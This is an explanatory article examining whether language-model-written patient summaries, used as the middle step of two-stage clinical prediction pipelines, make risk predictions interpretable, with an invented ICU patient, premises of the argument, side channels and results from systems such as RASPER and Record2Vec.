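# Do readable summaries written by language models make clinical predictions interpretable?

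## How a clinical prediction can pass through a written summary

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have a condition now or to have a later outcome, such as dying in hospital or returning within 30 days of discharge. Most of these models calculate the estimate directly from numbers. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built systems in which a language model first writes a short summary of the patient's record, and a second model then predicts the outcome from that summary. Designers often cite the readable summary as a reason to think that people can inspect the prediction itself.

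### Prediction models and the records they use

Doctors used prediction models long before language models existed. The Framingham score estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of a hip fracture or another fracture due to osteoporosis. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report studies of such models, lists both among the well-known examples and describes the models' main purpose as supporting decisions, such as whether to refer someone for more tests or start a treatment. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

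The predictions start from a patient's electronic health record. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes that one hospital in Boston keeps. Four of the systems described below use this database. A diagnosis code puts the patient in a standard category. *RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a discharge note also records how severe the symptoms were, how the patient responded to treatment and what the clinicians observed.

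Intensive care adds another difficulty because staff and machines measure things at very uneven intervals. *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prints one sample record in full. In it, heart rate appears every hour for thirteen hours and creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, appears once. A conventional model usually needs a complete grid, with a value for each variable at each hour. For 60 variables over 48 hours, that grid has 2,880 cells, many of them empty, and someone has to decide how to fill the gaps, perhaps with the average value or the last one measured.

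### One invented patient

The patient and all the numbers in the table below are invented. The table shows part of a 48-hour intensive-care record; the full record would include dozens of other variables.

| Hour | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 74 | no |
| 14 | 1.3 | not measured | 70 | no |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 62 | no |
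| 30 | not measured | not measured | 58 | started |
| 46 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 68 | yes |

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are clearing less. Lactate tends to build up when tissues get too little oxygen. A vasopressor is a drug that tightens blood vessels to keep blood pressure up. Rising creatinine, rising lactate and the need for a vasopressor all suggest that a patient is getting worse, and a doctor would recognize this without a computer.

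In the pipeline, an ordinary program first writes the record out as text, in sentences with no style at all: creatinine has value 1.1 in hour 2, value 1.3 in hour 14, and so on through every variable. A language model, the summarizer, receives that text along with an instruction. The instruction may ask for a short narrative, or it may set out slots for vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and notable events. Suppose the summarizer returns this:

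> Creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.9 mg/dL over the 48 hours. Lactate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 mmol/L. Mean blood pressure fell to 58 mmHg at hour 30, and staff started a vasopressor. By hour 46, with the patient on the drug, mean blood pressure had recovered to 68 mmHg.

Those four sentences go to a second model, the predictor, which estimates a 32% risk that the patient will die in hospital. (Statisticians also use "predictor" for an input variable such as age.)

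Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, give the arrangement a compact notation. A conventional model computes its prediction directly from the record X, as f(X). The two-stage pipeline computes

S = g(X), then prediction = h(S),

where g is the summarizer, S is the written summary and h is the predictor. Substituting one line into the other gives h(g(X)), and something follows from that at once. If two patients' records happen to produce the same summary word for word, the two patients get the same predicted risk, however much their records differ. The invented patient's creatinine of 1.6 at hour 26 is in X and missing from S. On this notation it can affect the 32% only through its effect on what the summarizer wrote. Real systems do not all keep to the notation, and some give the predictor other patient data as well.

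### From a paragraph to a percentage

One way to get from a four-sentence summary to a prediction of 32% is to instruct a language model to read the summary and answer with a number. Fan and colleagues do this, using the same language model to write the summary and then make the prediction.

The more common way uses an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026) describes the steps. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A language model converts the tokens into a list that has the same length however long the text is, and a small classifier takes that list as its input. The method works because texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists, but the individual numbers don't correspond to named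 concepts such as "kidneys".

The classifier is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and converts the total z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A total of zero gives a risk of 50%, and a large negative total gives a risk close to 0%. The invented patient's 32% comes from a total of about −0.75. The weights come from training on past patients whose outcomes are known.

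A single prediction of 32% is hard to call right or wrong, since the patient will either die or survive, so researchers test a model on many patients. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher risks to the patients who go on to have the outcome. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not.

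Suppose two patients die, the invented patient with a predicted risk of 32% and another with 60%. Three more patients, with predicted risks of 5%, 20% and 40%, survive. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in every pair except that of 32% and 40%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and ranking every pair correctly scores 1.

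*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The AUROC of 0.91 means that, among the 199,640 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, ADNEX gave the higher risk to the woman with cancer in about 91%. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Dividing every risk by 100 would not change it, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to need no major surgery. The division would destroy calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 32% of patients given a 32% risk of death die.

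### Why put a summary in the middle

Adding a summarizer makes the pipeline slower and more expensive, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge of their own system, and it adds another step where errors can occur. Designers accept these drawbacks for reasons that mostly have little to do with human readers.

Ji and colleagues' first reason for using summaries is to make models easier to move between hospitals. They describe how a team commonly builds a model at one hospital, tunes and deploys it, and then repeats most of the work at the next. Hospitals differ in their patients, in which tests they order and when, and sometimes in the units they report. The invented patient's first creatinine, 1.1 mg/dL, would appear as about 97 at a hospital that reports micromoles per litre, and a model fitted to the smaller numbers would give a meaningless result. The phrase "creatinine rose by about 70%" would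 be true at both hospitals. Ji and colleagues compare the summary to a handoff, the short account that a doctor gives a colleague at the end of a shift, which keeps what matters clinically and leaves out details specific to the equipment. Their system, Record2Vec, summarizes 48 hours of intensive-care data and embeds the summary, so that a predictor developed at one hospital can work at another.

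For similar reasons, Fan and colleagues built a system that turns two weeks of phone and wearable-sensor data into prose and predicts anxiety and depression scores from that prose. They hypothesise that descriptions of behaviour generalise to new groups of people better than raw sensor values do.

A related problem is the shortage of labelled patients, meaning those whose outcome is already on file. Small hospitals and researchers studying rare diseases have few of them. A classifier trained from scratch on twenty patients is unlikely to learn that rising lactate in someone on a vasopressor is a bad sign. A language model has already trained on a vast amount of text, including medical text, and its summary can make such connections explicit before the classifier is trained. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (Demirel, Shi and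 colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this situation. Its summaries organize the evidence for one particular prediction, and its smallest training sets have ten patients with the outcome and ten without. Ji and colleagues likewise tried adapting a predictor to a new hospital using 16 labelled patients.

Summaries are also shorter. In Record2Vec, the record written out as text has about 25 times as many tokens as the summary, and a language model takes longer and costs more to process a longer text. Clinical notes are also repetitive, and *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that duplicated material may make up over half of a note's content. *DistillNote* summarizes hospital admission notes at several lengths and trains models to predict heart failure from each, in order to measure how much useful information the summaries keep. The full notes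 average 412 words and the shortest summaries average 87.

Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues worry more about the decisive detail buried in a discharge note than about the note's length, so they train the summarizer on how well a predictor then forecasts readmissions and prescriptions. In *ReToP*, Lovon-Melgarejo, Damase-Michel and colleagues (2026) start instead from coded data, a sequence of visits with a value for each recorded feature, and train a language model to rewrite it as text that favours the features most useful for prediction.

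Papers usually treat readability as a secondary reason for using these summaries, if they mention it at all. Demirel and colleagues list ease of auditing among the practical advantages of their method, after its accuracy. Fan and colleagues call their summary an inspectable account of the evidence, but they spend most of their argument on new populations. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues warn that a more readable note is not necessarily more useful for prediction. Designers mostly chose and tuned these summaries for purposes other than readability, so a text that helps a predictor work across hospitals may not help a doctor understand a risk score.

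### Similar systems that work differently

Several other uses of language models in hospitals are easy to confuse with this pipeline. For example, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, convert the record to plain text and embed that text directly. Their method has no summary S, only a long transcript of X.

In the 2026 study *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, conventional machine-learning models first use data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict death, and a language model then writes an explanation. The explanation may be good, but it cannot have influenced the prediction because it was written afterwards.

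The most familiar related case is the chart summary that a language model writes only for clinicians. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, three language models summarized the notes of intensive-care patients, and intensive-care doctors judged the results for content and readability. Oss Boll and colleagues note that companies selling record systems have begun to deploy such summaries in hospitals. A summary of this kind can look just like the four sentences about the invented patient, but no predictor receives it.

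If a chart summary omits the vasopressor, a doctor may be misled or may open the chart and find the drug there, but no risk score changes. In the two-stage pipeline, the predictor works from the summary, so the same omission may change the 32% estimate before anyone reads the summary.

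## The argument from a readable summary to an interpretable prediction

Designers see the predictor's dependence on the summary as an advantage. They argue that if everything that affects the predicted risk has to pass through a few sentences of English, a person can read those sentences and see what the prediction is based on. Fan and colleagues make this argument for TimeSRL, their mental-health system.

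They start by noting that such systems now give clinicians a score with no reason attached. TimeSRL adds a summary of how the person slept, moved about and kept in touch with others. If the summary describes gradual withdrawal after disrupted sleep, and the clinician recognizes that pattern in the patient, the score becomes easier to act on. An implausible claim in the summary gives the clinician a specific reason to discount the score. Because the second stage receives only the summary, an expert could in principle correct the text before the model makes its prediction, though Fan and colleagues did not test this.

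A readable summary is appealing because a doctor can add information that the record lacks. Suppose the invented patient's doctor knows that staff started the vasopressor because a sedative, given for a scan, had lowered the patient's blood pressure. She adds this to the summary and runs the predictor again, and the predicted risk falls from 32% to 20%. The change shows her that the prediction depends on why the patient needed the drug. A conventional model with one column for vasopressors has no input for that reason.

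Fan and colleagues themselves caution that a readable summary "does not guarantee faithfulness". They trained the summarizer to support accurate predictions, so it may emphasize patterns that predict well but mean little to a clinician, or omit context a clinician would want.

### The same idea with named concepts

Researchers were basing predictions on readable intermediate steps well before language models could write summaries. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older design in which a model first predicts a fixed list of concepts that people have named in advance, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. They tested it on 36,369 data points from knee x-rays. The model scored ten concepts, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs, and used the scores to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. These ten scores take the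 place of the summary S in the two-stage pipeline.

The restriction did not make the grades less accurate. The best bottleneck models had a root-mean-square error of about 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for a standard model that predicted the grade directly from the x-ray. Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing some of its predicted concepts with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

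These corrections work only if the model makes its prediction from the concepts. If a model instead predicts both the concepts and the grade directly from the x-ray, changing "bone spur" to "no bone spur" does not affect the grade. If the last stage receives both the concepts and the x-ray, the correction has some effect, but nobody can isolate it because the model may also be detecting the bone spur in the image. Koh and colleagues call this direct route from the x-ray a side channel. They also point out that an edit shows how the model responds, not what would happen to the patient. For example, deleting the vasopressor from a summary does not show how the patient would respond if staff stopped the drug.

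The x-ray task suited the method unusually well because radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade. There is no such checklist for predicting death in hospital. Fan and colleagues similarly explain that they use free text because the patterns that predict mental health are too hard to list in advance.

Free-text summaries lack two safeguards that concept scores have, though. Each of the ten concepts had a recorded value, so Koh and colleagues could measure how accurately the model predicted it, but there is no correct summary to compare with TimeSRL's. Ten scores also leave much less room for hidden signals than a paragraph does. Even so, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how leaked information can undermine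 both how people interpret the concepts and how well correcting them works. A fluent summary therefore needs at least as much checking as a score labelled "bone spurs".

### What "interpretable" could mean here

In 2016 many machine-learning papers declared their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that it covered several distinct ideas. One was transparency, or understanding how a model works, which he considered at three levels:

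- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

Lipton separated all of these from post hoc explanation, an account produced after the prediction that played no part in making it.

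The two-stage pipeline is not transparent at any of these levels. TimeSRL's language model has about 4 billion parameters, too many for anyone to work through by hand. A logistic regression on an embedding is simple arithmetic, but its inputs are a long list of numbers without names, and decomposability requires each input to make sense individually. The training methods for large neural networks also lack the guarantees Lipton had in mind. The pipeline does have a readable stage between two unreadable ones. Lipton advised that any claim of interpretability should fix a specific definition, and the definition that fits this design is a narrow one, in which a person who reads the summary learns what determined the prediction.

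Rudin (2018) would set a higher standard. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues for models that people can follow directly. One of her examples uses three if-then rules to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years. The last rule predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use, which is based on more than 130 factors.

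Rudin objects to keeping a black box and building a second model to explain it. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the model's predictions, and even when the two agree, they may use different information. This objection does not strictly apply to a written summary, which is an input to the predictor and not an imitation of it. But the summarizer and the predictor are both black boxes in Rudin's sense, because both are functions too complicated for a person to comprehend.

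*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the most useful distinction for judging a text that is supposed to explain a prediction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either without being the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as when a judge relies on a convincing account of a risk score, but the account has little to do with how the model produced the score.

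Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean explanatory faithfulness. In hospitals, people may also call a summary faithful when it agrees with the chart, but this fidelity to the record is a separate property. The four sentences about the invented patient could match the chart exactly without explaining why the predictor returned 32%.

Their distinction implies that asking doctors whether they find the summaries sensible cannot establish that the summaries explain the model's predictions faithfully. Doctors can judge whether a text is convincing, but not whether it matches how the model works, because if they already knew that, they would not need the text. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a design because its inventors call it inherently interpretable, a claim they think should be tested like any other. They think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, and that researchers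 should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and which inputs.

### Explanations written after the prediction

Doctors and researchers have objected to explainable AI in medicine on grounds close to Rudin's. The best-known objection is a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. They argued that existing explanation methods are not reliable enough to support decisions about individual patients, and that rigorously validating the model is a more direct way to get the assurance people hope for from an explanation. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Babic and colleagues similarly object that the black box still makes the decision and the explanation leaves people with an "ersatz understanding" of it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds that post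 hoc methods are unstable, have limited fidelity to the model and are insufficiently validated in clinics.

Defenders of the two-stage pipeline can reply that its summary is not post hoc, unlike the report in *DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). There, a small neural network estimates the probability of Alzheimer's disease. A language model then takes that probability and the five features that most influenced it, and writes a report with a yes-or-no decision, a rationale and suggested next steps. The report cannot affect the probability, which has already been estimated.

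Three raters with clinical training assessed 60 of these reports. They agreed with the decision in every report and rated 94.2% as offering useful next steps. But they judged that only 45% referred explicitly to the key predictive features, and only 17.5% connected the explanation logically to the outcome. One report for physicians gave only age as its rationale, although other features had influenced the network more. So the raters could accept a decision without getting much explanation for it, even though the language model had been given the most influential features.

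TimeSRL generates the text first, and the score depends on it. Fan and colleagues rightly emphasize this difference, which answers the complaint that the rationale is disconnected from the decision. It does not answer the rest of the objection, because a summary that the predictor actually uses is still no substitute for validation and could also do harm. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognize.

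A text can also be the predictor's only input without being a good explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examined an earlier family of two-stage text systems, in which a selector picks out some of the words in a document and a predictor classifies the document from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation if they were provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the words could meet this standard and still mislead, either because the selector had already made the decision or because the selection carried a hidden code. Both problems can arise with written summaries.

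### Seven premises

To get from a readable summary to a prediction that a doctor can understand and rely on, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The prediction depends on the patient only through the summary.
2. The summary is true to the record and omits nothing important.
3. The summary reports evidence and not an unexplained verdict.
4. Its words carry their ordinary meaning and no more.
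5. The predictor responds to that meaning.
6. The predicted probability is right.
7. The reader judges better for having the summary.

Any one of the seven premises can fail while the other six hold. Premises 6 and 7 are unnecessary for someone who only wants to understand the model, since an interpretable prediction can still be wrong. Designers who recommend the summary to clinicians need both, because a clinician must decide how to act on the 32%.

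Suppose the predictor for the invented patient receives both the four-sentence summary and the full table of hourly measurements. The summary is accurate, and the doctor adds her remark about the sedative. This time the predicted risk hardly changes, because the table still contains the low blood pressure and the drug. The table is a side channel, and the doctor could not tell from the summary that the predictor receives it.

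Good calibration is poor evidence that a summary is complete. If the reader no longer has the table and the summarizer leaves out the vasopressor, the summary mentions only that mean blood pressure fell to 58 and recovered to 68, so the patient seems to have recovered unaided. The predicted 32% risk of death may still be well calibrated. If the summarizer leaves vasopressors out of every summary, and the predictor learned from summaries with the same gap, then about 32% of patients with a text like this one may really die.

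A summary can include a verdict without containing any factual error. If the original summary had a fifth sentence, "Overall, this patient is at high risk of death," the predictor could take its number from that sentence alone. The doctor would then be studying the creatinine and lactate to find the reasons for a judgement that the summarizer made and did not explain. In an example from Fan and colleagues, an untrained model ended its summary of two weeks of sensor data by calling the pattern consistent with anxiety. The second stage then gave the maximum anxiety score of 6, when the correct score was 1. Demirel and colleagues separate evidence from verdict by instructing a language model to delete phrases such as "raises concern" and "suggests" and to leave diagnoses, measurements and dates alone.

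Deleting phrases won't reveal that a verdict shaped the choice of facts. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was disappointed only that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and classifies this one as negative for that reason. It has also learned to select the kind of words that people would cite as reasons, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then returns "negative", and the explanation omits "Iran", the word that determined the result.

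Wording can also carry a signal that readers miss. For example, the summarizer might tend to write "required a vasopressor" for patients whose records look hopeless and "received a vasopressor" for the rest. A doctor would read the two phrases as meaning much the same, but a predictor trained on thousands of summaries could learn that the first goes with worse outcomes. This leakage gives the predictor information about the outcome that a reader does not get from the summary's meaning.

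Jacovi and Goldberg looked for something similar in their two-stage systems. They trained a separate classifier to guess each system's decision using only the positions of the selected words. The classifier beat chance in every case where training succeeded, though sometimes barely. On film reviews, it guessed one system's decisions correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nothing in the design prevented the predictors from using the positions too, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that the predictors did.

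Even when the wording contains no hidden information, the predictor may not respond to its meaning. A doctor would be relieved to read "lactate fell from 3.4 to 2.0" instead of "lactate rose from 2.0 to 3.4". If the predictor returns 32% for both, it may be responding to the mere mention of lactate. Doctors often measure lactate in patients they are worried about, so a predictor could give reasonable probabilities from the mention alone, without using the direction of the change.

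The sixth premise can fail even when nothing is wrong with the text. Suppose that of every hundred patients given a risk near 32%, only fifteen die. The doctor knows what evidence the predictor had, and the predictor may rank patients very well, but she will think this patient's risk is about twice what it is.

Finally, even if the probability is right, the doctor may decide no better than before. She may already have known about the creatinine and the lactate, or she may misjudge how the predictor used them, since the summary contains the evidence but not the weight given to each item. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who saw "asthma" in a summary would probably assume that it had raised the predicted risk, and might adjust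 the probability in the wrong direction.

Better decisions would not show that the other premises are true either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Likewise, a trial in which doctors made better decisions with the summary would not establish whether the summary showed them what had determined the risk.

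## Whether the whole prediction passes through the summary

The argument for readable summaries starts from the premise that the predictor gets information about the patient only from the summary. This is the easiest premise to check, because it depends on what the designers connected to the predictor and not on what any model learned. But even if it holds, a reader still doesn't know how much the summarizer left out or which parts of the summary the predictor used.

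### The bottleneck condition

A system meets the bottleneck condition if, for a given summary S, the rest of the record X cannot change the prediction:

P(prediction | S, X) = P(prediction | S).

The vertical bar means "given". The condition uses probabilities because a language model can return slightly different numbers for the same text. It allows this random variation as long as the variation does not depend on the patient.

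In a system that meets the condition, attaching the invented patient's summary to another patient's record would leave the predicted risk at 32%. The experiment isn't necessary, because a complete list of the predictor's inputs shows whether a system meets the condition. TimeSRL, for example, meets it.

Small inputs that bypass the summary are easy to overlook. Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to predict outcomes for surgical patients at three Seattle hospitals. In some of their tests, the model worked from a summary of up to ten earlier clinical notes, but the prompt also contained the planned procedure and the diagnosis. Strictly, these additions are a side channel, but they do little harm to a reader because both are short texts that anyone could print beside the summary. A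 side channel of unlabeled numbers is a more serious problem.

A system can also meet the condition without helping the reader. If the summarizer copied out the whole record, the predictor would depend only on S, but the reader would still have to read the whole record. The bottleneck helps a reader only if S is short, which means leaving out some of the record.

### What a summary can lose

A summary is sufficient for an outcome if it keeps everything in the record that bears on that outcome:

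P(outcome | S, X) = P(outcome | S).

Sufficiency is about what happens to the patient, while the similar-looking bottleneck condition is about what the model does. Designers can guarantee the bottleneck condition by connecting the parts correctly, but they can only estimate from data how far a summary falls short of sufficiency.

Suppose a summarizer never mentions vasopressors, so 200 patients get the same summary. Of the 100 who received vasopressors, 40 die, and of the 100 who did not, 10 die. Someone with the records could give the first group a risk of 40% and the second a risk of 10%, but someone with only the summaries can do no better than 25% for everybody. A system that predicts only from the summaries fully meets the bottleneck condition, yet its AUROC among these patients is 0.50, compared with 0.70 from the records, counting ties as half.

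The best possible prediction from the record is at least as good as the best possible prediction from the summary, because anyone who holds the record can run the summarizer and then make whatever prediction the summary allows. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality and write it as I(S; Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where S is the summary, X is the record, Y is the outcome, and I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

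The inequality assumes that the summarizer has no information about the patient beyond what is in the record. A language model also uses general medical knowledge, such as what rising lactate tends to mean, but that is not information about the patient. A doctor who adds a sentence about a sedative that isn't in the record supplies new information, so the inequality doesn't cover her summary.

Second, the inequality compares the best possible predictors, and real ones are often much worse. A summary can therefore improve a real prediction by making the evidence easier to use. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found such an improvement in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, using questions about synthetic clinical reports. Small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, summarized the reports for each question, and a larger model answered from the summaries.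 The best combination was 4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o reading the full text.

Chung and colleagues found that replacing the original notes with summaries made GPT-4 Turbo slightly worse at four tasks, including predicting admission to intensive care, and slightly better at three, including predicting death in hospital. An equal or better score with summaries doesn't show that they kept all the useful evidence, because the summarizer may have dropped some of it along with a larger amount of distracting text.

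He and colleagues also tried to measure the loss more directly. Their method measures how much more probable a summary is given its own record than given the other records in the collection. A sentence such as "the patient was admitted and treated" is about equally probable for every record, so it scores close to zero. A summary that could have come from only one of 16 records scores 4 bits, the maximum for a collection of that size. This score is less suited to clinical use because it measures information about the record, I(X; S), rather than the outcome, so a summary full of distinctive but irrelevant detail would score well.

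Their experiments suggest that the loss occurs mainly during summarization. Enlarging one summarizer from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made the final answers 1.6 times as accurate, but enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion improved accuracy by at most 12%. When the error came from the summarizer, the summary contained no answer in 33% of cases, lacked necessary details in another 30%, and contained a wrong answer in the rest. A larger predictor can do little to correct these errors because it does not receive the original text.

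### RASPER's second route

RASPER, the system that Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues built to predict readmissions and prescriptions, doesn't meet the bottleneck condition, and its designers didn't intend it to. They wanted to combine the information in a patient's discharge notes with the codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures, so they built one route for the notes and another for the codes.

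On the text route, a small language model summarizes the discharge note from each earlier visit, and the system joins the summaries with the most recent first. On the other route, a neural network called RETAIN compresses the codes from those visits into one representation of the patient, which a further layer turns into eight vectors of 2,304 numbers each. The system places these vectors in front of the summary, in positions that would normally hold words. The predictor, also a language model, processes the vectors and up to 512 tokens of summary together before producing a risk.

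The eight vectors don't stand for any words, so no one can read them. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by removing it and testing what was left. The table gives the AUROC for predicting readmission in two databases of patients from the same Boston hospital. The last row shows RETAIN alone, as a separate model.

| What the predictor receives | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
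|---|---|---|
| Summaries and codes (full RASPER) | 0.704 | 0.725 |
| Original notes and codes | 0.674 | 0.691 |
| Summaries without codes | 0.661 | 0.685 |
| Codes without any text | 0.657 | 0.673 |

The model predicts better with summaries than with the original notes, which supports the designers' main claim. But removing the codes hurts its predictions more than replacing the summaries with the original notes. In MIMIC-III, the summaries alone and the codes alone rank patients about equally well, and the two together do clearly better than either. A doctor who sees only the summary is therefore missing an input that matters about as much as the summary does. Two patients with identical summaries can get different predicted risks, and she couldn't tell why from the text.

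The training makes this worse for her. RASPER rewards the summarizer when the final prediction improves, which is meant to favour evidence that complements the codes instead of duplicating them. If the codes already record heart failure, the summarizer gains little by mentioning it. The summary could then omit the diagnosis because the predictor already has it, even if it is one of the main reasons for a high risk.

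Printing the codes beside the summary would help, since each code has a readable name, but it would give the doctor a lot to read. In MIMIC-III, the average patient has about 29 diagnoses, 79 medications and 7 procedures on file. Even with all the evidence that went into the prediction, the doctor would have no way to see how RETAIN had used it.

These AUROC figures describe whole groups of patients. They don't show how often the codes decide an individual prediction, and a model built without codes may use its summaries differently from one that has both. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a test that would fit this case. The test keeps the trained model but replaces the contents of the side channel with values drawn from the training data at large, which removes any information about the individual.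 The share of predictions that stay the same is the model's Sidechannel Independence Score.

For RASPER, this would mean giving the predictor a patient's real summary along with code vectors from other patients. Suppose the predicted risk of readmission falls from 62% to 41%. With a cut-off at 50%, the decision changes, and the doctor learns that the summary alone did not support the original decision. A fall from 62% to 52% would not change the decision, so for risk scores it would be better to report the size of the shift as well. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues don't report a test of this kind.

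There is some reason to expect a model to use a side channel whenever it has one. Debot and Marra trained several models on images, with named concepts on one route and unlabelled numbers on the other. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the unlabelled numbers, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task for which the concepts were enough.

When the researchers penalized this reliance during training, the models used the side channel much less, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, one simple model's accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Nobody knows whether the loss would be as small with clinical text. The RASPER results suggest it might be larger, since RASPER's summaries and codes seem to carry partly different information.

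### Record2Vec and the step after the summary

Record2Vec, by Ji and colleagues, has no side channel, because the predictor receives only the embedding of the summary. They train neither the summarizer nor the embedding model for the task. The same summary always produces the same embedding, so the bottleneck condition holds.

Under this condition, the summary contains everything the predictor could have used about the patient, but the predictor may not have used all of it. The embedding is a second compression and, by the data processing inequality, it can lose information about the patient but cannot add any, like the first. For example, the summary could include the sentence about the invented patient's vasopressor, and the embedding could retain almost no trace of it.

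A comparison by Ji and colleagues shows how much this second step matters. They trained a predictor of death in hospital on one group of patients and tested it on another, computing the embedding in several ways. Their usual method gave an AUROC of 0.72. Of the five alternatives, three did about as well and two fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A doctor reading the summaries could not have told which versions worked, because they all used the same text.

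The system's main results come from three groups of intensive-care patients:

- MIMIC-IV, with 57,212 stays and 60 variables
- HiRID, with 32,216 stays and 64 variables
- PPICU, a private dataset from another hospital system, with 39,000 stays and 75 variables

For each group, the researchers predicted death, remaining length of stay, the next day's measurements, the use of two kinds of drug, and which blood tests staff would order. When they trained and tested within the same group, Record2Vec was best or tied for best on 13 of the 15 tasks. The AUROC for death was between 0.89 and 0.93.

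They then trained on HiRID or MIMIC-IV and tested on PPICU. Record2Vec was best or tied for best on all ten tasks, and its AUROC for predicting death was 0.72 with either training set. Conventional models that fill in a grid of hourly values fell to 0.50.

These results compare Record2Vec with other kinds of system. To find out what the summary contributes, Ji and colleagues ran a control that skipped the summarizer and embedded the record written out as plain text. The table shows the AUROC for death with no summary and with each of three summarizers. These figures are mostly lower than the main results on death, because for those Ji and colleagues picked the best of several predictors.

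| Trained on → tested on | No summary | Llama 3.1 | MedGemma | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID → HiRID | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-IV → MIMIC-IV | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PPICU → PPICU | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| HiRID → PPICU | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-IV → PPICU | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| PPICU → MIMIC-IV | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
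| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
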